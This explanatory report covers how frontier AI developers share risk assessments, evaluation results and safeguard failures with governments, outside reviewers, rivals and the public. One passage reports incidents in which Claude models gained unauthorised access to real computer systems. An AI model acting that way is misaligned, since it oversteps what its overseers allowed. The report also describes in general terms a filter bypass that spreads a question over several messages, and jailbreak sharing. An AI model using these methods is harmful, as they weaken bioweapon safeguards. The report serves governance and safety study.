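# Disclosing AI Risk Assessments to Third Parties: What to Share, What to Withhold and When to Update

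## What an AI risk assessment is and why outsiders ask to see it

An AI risk assessment is a developer's reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe harms from its models are, together with the evidence for that judgement. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability, write these assessments mainly about extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or sabotaging the organisation using it. They do most of this work themselves, and most of the evidence stays inside the company. Disclosure policy concerns how much of that evidence developers should share with the public, governments, outside reviewers and other developers, and when.

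### From a threat to a decision

An assessment begins by describing a specific way harm could happen, which practitioners call a threat model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its February *Risk Report* (2026), in which an individual or small group with limited resources uses an AI model to obtain a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. Anthropic reasoned that such attacks have been rare and caused limited casualties, but that a pathogen can cause pandemic-scale damage and a capable model could raise novices to the level of experts. It put biological weapons ahead of chemical ones because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic casualties, giving the authorities time to notice. People do attempt this kind of misuse, and Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) lists biological misuse among the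 activity the company had disrupted since December 2025.

The developer then tests whether the model has the capability that the threat requires. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, and the others used Claude models with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (give or take 13 points) and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. The "uplift" is each Claude group's score divided by the control group's, which was about 2.5 for Opus 4 and 1.7 for Sonnet 4. Both were below 2.8, the threshold Anthropic had set for its stronger tier of protections. All the participants who used Opus 4 ran into critical failures.

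Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience, however, questioned Opus 4 over three days and noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Anthropic gave the model the stronger protections even though it had scored below the threshold in the trial. Anthropic later explained that it did this as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. The February report mainly covered a newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, on which the company had not repeated the trial. It runs that expensive test only on models whose tier of protection is still in doubt.

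The assessment next describes the safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk. The main safeguard against the bioweapon threat is a set of automatic filters that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content as it appears. Anthropic also vets the customers it exempts from the filters, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

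The developer can judge the remaining risk only after that. Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" and gave reasons for doubt. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning the practical skill that turns theory into a working result. The tests also used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, because nobody can responsibly run the real ones.

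The last step is to decide whether to proceed. Anthropic concluded that developing and deploying AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because this work keeps the company in a position to do other beneficial things. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. This step relies more on judgment than any other in the process, and the people who make the decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

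In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic corrected the February rating from very low to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The error was in the February assessment's account of the safeguards, not in the capability tests, and it occurred because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a place where harm could occur.

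### Where assessments appear

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks, usually with thresholds that require stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

A system card comes out with a new model and reports its evaluations (tests of what the model can do or tends to do) and safeguards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, for instance, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. The company called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

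A periodic report covers a developer's models together, on a schedule that does not depend on releases. The main example is Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which the company weighs capabilities against safeguards to judge the overall level of risk. A confidential filing goes to a regulator and can contain details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. One example is the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give to the European Commission's AI Office.

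### How disclosure became an expectation

The proposal to share assessments before release predates nearly all of these documents. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggested that developers show them to auditors, outside researchers, regulators or the public "for comment and critique". Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to share both the test results and their reasons for thinking deployment safe in light of them. Readers need those reasons to interpret the results. An uplift of 2.5, for example, means little to a reader who does not know why the company set its threshold at 2.8, or why it then acted as though the model had crossed that threshold.

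In October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) extended the idea beyond a single moment before release. It proposed that developers regularly update governments and other AI companies on their risk assessments and safeguards, with regard for commercially sensitive information, and add unscheduled updates after major developments. The updates would cover which tests the developer runs on which models, how it monitors its safeguards, and which teams and individuals take part. The government described the paper as a menu and required none of these practices.

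At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made their own commitments, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as public transparency, with further detail for trusted actors such as a developer's home government. The companies kept an exception for sensitive commercial information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of the providers it compared had committed to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments, while most listed just the kinds of risk they covered. Binding law began to replace voluntary commitments in 2025. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites public frameworks and private reports to regulators under the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

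### The case for showing the work

A developer knows far more about its models than the people who would suffer if its judgement were wrong. The UK government called this a "large information asymmetry" and said the pace of progress makes it worse. The gap is almost total in the bioweapon example. A pandemic could kill anyone, including people who don't use AI, but nobody outside the company can repeat the trial with the safeguards removed unless the company provides the model.

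The developer also has commercial reasons to rate risks leniently, since a rating of "high" could delay a product. Bommasani and colleagues cite two older industries as examples of where this can lead. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The tobacco evidence came out largely through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years.

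The California report does not claim that AI companies share those motives. The comparison is also loose because tobacco executives hid conclusions they knew to be true, whereas an AI company is more likely to sincerely believe a weak argument for its own product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one such argument. In its February report, Anthropic gave a rating of "very low" to the risk that its models would automate research and development with catastrophic results. Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 of its own technical staff, none of whom thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. After reading the report and some unpublished material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating, and cited significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument. This was a criticism of the argument for low risk,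 not a finding that the risk was high. Still, a reader who saw only the rating would not have known that the argument behind it was disputed.

Once the reasoning is public, specialists can challenge particular premises. Anthropic, for example, had listed tacit knowledge among its uncertainties. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Biologists can publicly debate how far a case from chemistry applies to growing a virus. Reviewers at MCNAIR similarly challenged the reasoning behind the bioweapon conclusion for Claude Mythos 5.1, and urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk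 assessments.

Independent review is ordinary practice outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, explicitly calls for it, although there is little consensus on how to disclose the results of outside assessments of AI.

Outsiders often want to know how thoroughly a company has looked for problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked what period, models and types of evaluation were covered by the 141,006 test runs the company had reviewed, and whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Rival developers are another audience. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters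 partly so that others could check for the same fault.

Some developers agree that disclosure should be mandatory. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a legal duty to publish safety frameworks and system cards, partly because companies could otherwise stop disclosing voluntarily as models became more powerful.

### The worries on the other side

Disclosure can help attackers. Shevlane and colleagues recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A weapons programme could likewise learn from a published test result that a route works. Evaluators' techniques for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model are more directly useful, as are their test datasets, which others could use to train models. In the bioweapon trial, the best of the graded plans might help a would-be attacker a good deal, while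 the score of 63% is of very little use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects that developers may publish less about some aspects of their AI systems because criminals and states already misuse such systems.

Sharing an assessment can also help rivals, which may harm safety as well as the developer's profits. Results shared before a release may alert competitors to the coming product, and Shevlane and colleagues feared that those competitors would rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. A company that learned it was falling behind might do the same to catch up. The researchers suggested that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected behaviour in their models, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until deployment.

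The cost objection is weaker, at least for the largest companies, because developers already produce much of this information for their own use, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Anthropic would exempt smaller firms altogether, and has suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry can still become more open with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. In the 2024 index they cite, major developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about safeguards. Those scores left plenty of room for improvement, but a company that now publishes hundred-page risk reports has less, because the passages it still leaves out are more likely to be sensitive.

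The remaining worry is that companies will write their reports to please readers. If developers train models to pass the published tests, the scores stop indicating risk. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars passing emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road, and recommend keeping some tests private. A company can also fill a long document with accurate statements and leave out the one that would change a reader's mind. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces any real change in conduct. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Longer reports do not solve this problem, because the public cannot tell from a document what the company left out. Someone outside the company has to be able to compare the published version with the evidence behind it.

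## Who should receive which information

A document detailed enough for that comparison would often be unsafe to publish. Developers can avoid this problem through tiered disclosure, which means sharing versions of the same assessment with different levels of detail. The public gets a summary, governments and outside reviewers see confidential evidence, and other developers learn what they need to fix the same weakness in their own models. Anthropic's policy worked roughly like this when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored it in 2025. The company promised to publish summaries of its evaluation results and to share results with government bodies, its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors. The policy earned 90% for sharing results but 50% for replication, because it did not require outsiders to repeat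 the tests.

### Starting from the reader

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend that a company choose what goes into each version by asking who will read it and what they have to decide. Investors choose where to put money, governments make and enforce rules, civil society groups defend people's rights, and researchers plan safety work, so no single report will satisfy them all. A benchmark score may be useful to a researcher or customer but mean very little to an investor or policymaker. Both writers have a stake in the idea, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, the nonprofit whose recommendations they discuss, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

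Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, is based on the accounting notion of materiality. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Companies should leave out the rest, because long disclosures can make material information hard to find. An annex matches types of report to readers, and rates system cards and incident reports as primary documents for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. Investors and civil society groups are expected to use system cards less, and incident reports hardly at all.

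A fact about a frontier risk can be both material and dangerous to disclose. The exact wording that gets past a bioweapon filter could well influence a regulator's decision, but it would also help an attacker. The draft mainly covers company-wide reports and has no rule for such facts.

### Sorting the evidence by recipient

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out a scheme that does. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. They begin by sorting what a developer knows into three classes:

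- Development and deployment: the model's architecture, computing power, data and training methods, the training runs under way or planned, and the uses the developer expects.
- Risks and harms: evaluation results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses.
- Safeguards: alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developer intends), monitoring, security standards, and the screening of staff and customers, including cases where these procedures failed.

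They would share development and deployment information only with government, and information about risks and safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts in universities and civil society. The public would receive neither. Their reasoning is that rivals could exploit details of how a company builds its models, but need to know about dangers and defences to improve their own. Governments need all of the information to judge a model's risks for themselves, much as aviation regulators inspect new aircraft technology.

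To receive risk information, a government body should be able to protect it, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Experts need secure systems too, along with knowledge that officials lack and a habit of looking for exploitable weaknesses. Developers should receive information only if they contribute some, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding.

Kolt and colleagues would restrict sharing further. A developer might tell a biosecurity agency about a dangerous biological capability without telling the rest of the government. It could also remove its name from reports to competitors, although its choice of tests might still identify it. To discourage companies from dropping out, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each company pay a deposit when it joins and get it back gradually as it takes part in good faith.

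In their cybersecurity example, only government would receive the locations of the data centres used for training and the known flaws in the training software. Government, other developers and experts would all learn the results of attempts to break into the company's systems, and would get full reports if somebody stole or leaked the model's weights.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap, giving alignment techniques as an example. An alignment technique is both a capability of the model, which would restrict it to government, and a safeguard, which would allow sharing it with competitors. Sharing a good technique may help rivals build a better product, but keeping it secret leaves their models less safe. The paper leaves the question open, offering lists of examples for cybersecurity and biology rather than a precise definition.

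The biology list has the same problem. Evaluations of a model's biological science capabilities, including tacit knowledge, go only to government, but the results of "biorisk capability evaluations" go to all three recipients. Anthropic's bioweapon trial could fit under either heading. A company that wanted to keep an awkward result from outside experts could therefore file it under development. Only the government could notice this, because no other recipient sees all three classes of information.

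### What each recipient can do with it

Members of the public decide whether to use a product, which laws to support and how far to trust a company. A summary lets them put pressure on a developer, but they cannot verify it, and attackers can read it too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends publishing high-level summaries of a company's internal governance and giving the sensitive details, such as which employees can use unreleased models, to regulators and trusted third parties.

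A government can use a risk assessment to decide whether to order more tests, write new rules or prepare for an attack. It can compel a company to act, which no other recipient can, and it can compare the company's evidence with its own intelligence. However, Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, worried that details might leak to rivals or criminals, so they proposed a small, secure unit and a written protocol for who may pass on each item. They suggested staffing the unit with one policy manager and two subject experts, which would limit leaks but leave three people to understand the evaluations of every leading developer.

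They also saw that a duty to hand over bad results might discourage companies from running the tests that produce them. They proposed giving developers assurances about how officials would use the information, and perhaps protection from liability. Kolt and colleagues raise the same concern and propose a legal safe harbour. A safe harbour could also shield a company whose report reveals negligence, so its terms would need to protect the act of reporting and not the conduct reported.

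Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to detect than a leak. A government that depends on voluntary reports has a reason not to offend the companies that send them.

Outside reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. They can bring expertise that a government lacks and find errors before a release, but they usually cannot force the developer to correct those errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even reviewers without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to assess risk. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), what the public learns from a review depends on the agreement behind it and can range from nothing to a detailed report.

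Reviewers are also open to capture, because developers control their access and may help write the standards they apply. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to create a safety standards body without government oversight. Even if such a body were technically excellent, its founders would both supply the evidence and shape the standard for judging it.

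### Before a product exists

Disclosing risk assessments is harder before training, when there is no model to test. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could disclose before a major training run.

| What the company would share | What it is good for | Why the company might hold back |
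|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Evaluators can plan their work; schools and job centres can prepare | Rivals could infer release dates and costs |
| Expected computing power | Governments can see whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Rivals could infer performance and costs |
| Description of the training data | Governments can look for biological data and ask about protection from tampering | Good data is a competitive advantage; details could support copyright lawsuits |
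| Expected capability and risk level | Governments can prepare for new dangers | Rivals could infer performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Outsiders can judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Details could help hackers |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing clusters | Governments can rule out secret training runs | Rivals could infer costs; attackers could choose a target |
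| Security measures | Governments can see where the company needs help | Details could reveal weaknesses |
| Who will evaluate the model, with what resources and how much time | Outsiders can later check whether the company kept its word | Very little |

Several of these items are more useful together. For example, a government can compare a company's predictions with its training plans by using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If the company predicts a modest model but plans an enormous training run, the government can ask why. This check is rough, and Belfield warns that training can produce surprises even after careful prediction. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Belfield considers the burden on companies small.

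Belfield gives a clear answer on only some of the eight items. Companies can safely publish who will do the evaluations, because they normally name the evaluators after training anyway. They should say publicly only that their security measures are sufficient to meet their commitments, and give the details to their home government. For the dates, computing power, data, expected capability and clusters, Belfield sets out the commercial cost and the social benefit and says the two must be weighed against each other. This leaves open the hardest question, which is how much of this information to publish. A trusted home government could receive all eight items, provided it can keep them secret.

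Information given before training goes out of date. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a report that grows more complete at each stage, from before training until after deployment. Governments would ideally have at least a month's notice before training starts and again before deployment.

### What developers tell one another

Other developers can act on a warning faster than anyone else, because they can test their own models for the same flaw that day. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards); threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients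 may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their own evaluations or safeguards. The information-sharing pilot covers the four founders plus Amazon and Meta.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which everyone contributes to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, that a defined event has happened. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected company mostly does itself.

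If telling a competitor about a near miss created a legal duty to report it, companies would tell competitors less. A government that receives reports may also have nobody able to act on them. The Forum therefore wants precise definitions of a reportable incident and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. Its argument about near misses is still reasonable, but the Forum has so far piloted its exchange only among members, so a near miss discussed only there would not reach any authority.

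Little is publicly known about how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The May brief credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any, and neither document gives the number of exchanges.

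The think tank FDD (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company were planning to use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked distillation attacks, in which someone trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Because these attacks threaten the companies' business as well as their security, their cooperation is only weak evidence that they would share a finding that embarrassed them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to include governments.

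Competition law complicates these exchanges. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most safety cooperation would probably be lawful under that test. The danger is that companies might reveal commercial information, such as a release date or a pricing plan, along with a safety finding. A rival given access to an unreleased model might be able to infer either. Uncertainty about the law may be enough to deter companies, and US agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead favours an exemption like the one that lets companies exchange information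 about cyber threats.

The antitrust disputes of 2026 have mostly concerned agreements to slow AI development. The lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accuses the companies of making such an agreement, not of sharing test results. Companies have also asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for such agreements, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

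A company that only wants to warn others about a jailbreak is in a much safer legal position, because it can leave out its commercial plans and send the warning through a third party or a government. Belfield points out that publishing sensitive information, or giving it to a government, should not raise any competition concerns, whereas passing it privately to a few rivals might. If a finding is safe to publish, publishing it therefore carries less legal risk than sharing it privately with a competitor.

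### One failed test in four versions

In this invented example, a developer hires testers before releasing a model. The testers find that spreading a dangerous question over several messages gets past the model's bioweapon filter in 31 of 200 attempts. The same filter protects a model already on sale and has had the flaw for six weeks. After a repair, the method works in 2 of 200 attempts. Each version of the disclosure carries the same case number, so anyone who holds two versions can compare them.

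The public version might read:

> In Case 14, testers found a way around the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The method worked in 31 of 200 attempts and affected a model on sale from 2 March to 13 April. The company has repaired the filter, and the method now works in 2 of 200 attempts. A search of conversations from those six weeks found no misuse. The company has raised its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low". The government and an outside reviewer have the full evidence.

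A customer can decide whether this is acceptable, and a journalist can ask why the flaw lasted six weeks. An attacker cannot learn from the notice how the method works.

> This report on case 14 is confidential and intended for the government. The attached transcripts contain the method and the model's answers. Two biologists judged that 9 of the 31 answers would save an expert time, and that none would be enough for a novice. The company plans to release its next model, which uses the same filter, on 20 May. Does the agency know of anyone trying this method?

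Officials could run their own tests before 20 May or ask the company to wait. This version would do serious damage if it leaked, so the company might send the transcripts only to the agency's biosecurity staff.

> Case 14 is for the outside reviewer. The file contains all 200 attempts before the repair and all 200 after it, the scoring rules, both versions of the filter, and the terms staff used to search the conversations. Does this evidence support a rating of "low"?

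The reviewer might discover that staff searched only in English. The company would then have to correct its public statement that it found no misuse, or at least say that the search covered only English.

> Case 14 is for other developers. Filters that check each message separately can miss a question that a user spreads over several messages. Checking the whole conversation stopped most of the twenty examples below, which are all on harmless topics. Recipients may use this information only to test and improve safeguards.

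A competitor can test its own filter on the examples without learning the model's name, training methods or release date. If the developer had instead solved the problem by retraining the model, it would face the difficulty that Kolt and colleagues left unresolved. It might tell competitors that retraining worked and give the method only to the government, but the competitors' models would stay vulnerable until they developed a method themselves.

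## What to report about evaluations and the level of risk

Readers of any version of an assessment have to judge whether the tests support its conclusion, such as "the risk is low". To do that, they need to follow the company's reasoning from the threat it considered, through the test and its result, to the risk rating. If the report skips a step, readers have to trust the company on everything that depends on that step.

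### From the threat to the rating

The threat comes first in an evaluation report because the same score can be reassuring for one threat and worrying for another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed standard for reporting results from chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The standard was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It recommends that companies describe the attacker, the kind of weapon and the help the model would have to give. Its sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is much more relevant to the threat than a test of whether the model can recite facts about viruses.

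Next, the company should say which version of the model it tested and whether safeguards were on. Developers often test a snapshot from before training has finished, which may be weaker than the version they release. With safeguards on, a model that refuses every question about viruses will do badly on a virology test however much it knows, but an attacker who gets past the refusals will have access to that knowledge. If a company tested only an earlier version, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it estimate how much the released model's abilities differ.

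For each evaluation, readers need the number of questions, their format, the scoring method and at least one example. They also need to know which scores would have been reassuring and which would have been alarming. In one sample text, a company says before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. The company should set the threshold before running the test, because otherwise it could choose one slightly above the model's score.

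A low score also means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Evaluators call this work elicitation. They may give the model tools, let it reason for longer, reword the questions, or allow many attempts and keep the best. An attacker with a month can do all of this, so a score from an afternoon of simple prompting may badly underestimate the danger. The report should state what the testers tried and how much time and computing power they used.

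The report should also state who wrote the answer key, who ran the test and who graded the answers. For human graders, McCaslin and colleagues ask for their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. For an AI grader, they ask which model it was and whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. AI graders have tended to give higher marks to models from their own family.

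Anthropic's bioweapon trial shows why results need a measure of uncertainty. The uplift for Claude Opus 4 was about 2.5, below the threshold of 2.8. Its group scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are a margin of error on the average, the score could be from 50% to 76% and the uplift from 2.0 to 3.0, a range that includes the threshold, even before allowing for error in the control group's score. Readers therefore need to know whether the 13 points are that margin of error or the spread between individual participants.

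The trial is also a good example of contrary evidence. Someone who saw the score but not the concerns of Deloitte's specialists would not understand why Anthropic gave the model stronger protections. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, and to say how long staff had to interpret them before release, since a company that received its results the night before a launch probably did not think about them for long.

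The last step is to explain how the results led to the rating and what would have led to a different one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an unusually explicit example in its threshold for automated research and development (R&D). A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic defines doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Progress has then doubled in speed when a single year brings a gain of about 81 times. An outsider can dispute this definition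 or hold Anthropic to it later, although only Anthropic has the full figures on its own progress.

### Two checklists

Section 3.3 of the same policy lists what a Risk Report must contain. The list covers many of the same topics as STREAM but goes into detail on different ones.

| What readers need | Anthropic's policy | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | How the company chose its threats, and a description of each | Attacker, kind of weapon and capability of concern |
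| Model version | All models the report covers, with no rule on snapshots | Exact version, and which safeguards were on |
| Test and threshold | Evaluations and results, and whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds | Number and type of questions, scoring, an example, and the scores that would settle the matter |
| Elicitation | Nothing specific | Techniques used, in enough detail to judge them |
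| Who did the work | Internal and external tests "as appropriate" | Origin of the answer key, graders and how far they agreed |
| Uncertainty | Nothing specific | Error measures, number of runs and a human or other baseline |
| Contrary evidence | A general promise to investigate and share the case for risk | Notable disagreements about the results |
| Reasoning | Risk left after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and whether the benefits justify it | Conclusion about capability, and what would have changed it |

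Anthropic could satisfy its own list by naming a test and giving the score, because the policy does not set a minimum level of detail. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to prevent this. It replaces vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether someone independent checked the answer key. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting it completely. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the company has published it elsewhere, so that readers don't have to piece the evidence together from several documents. Companies can leave out dangerous details without losing points if they show them to an independent party and include that party's statement about them.

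However, McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided that readers can see the flaws. STREAM also covers only what a model can do, not the filters and security measures that determine how much of that ability an attacker could use. Its first version does not apply to human trials like the one Deloitte graded.

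Anthropic's policy goes further, requiring the company to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company must also review what has happened since the last report, including changes to safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and missed safety goals. If Anthropic finds that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because competitors would do so anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A good report would use STREAM for each test and Anthropic's policy for the argument based on the tests.

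### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed.

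Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, but no company came close to meeting that many on any single test. On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things, so each could have improved its report by adding details that the others included. For example, on a virology test that all three used in some form, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

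Some of these omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable in this area. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version had probably become too easy to tell the two models apart. OpenAI disclosed the format but did not explain how it might affect the comparison.

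Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors Gemini. Anthropic included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed would have helped a great deal and revealed very little.

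None of the three companies gave an example question for any test, fully described its elicitation, or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Reed and colleagues suggest that it share them more publicly. Anthropic already published a threshold for each test but did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a higher or lower rating.

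These findings are a poor guide to what OpenAI and Google publish now, because they describe three documents from one season and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides a newer comparison from outside the companies. It describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment used the same four-week period for all four companies, which avoids the problem of comparing documents that cover different dates.

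Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between results and methods in a broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked the companies to submit transparency reports. For six that did not, including Anthropic, they gathered public information with help from AI agents and checked it by hand.

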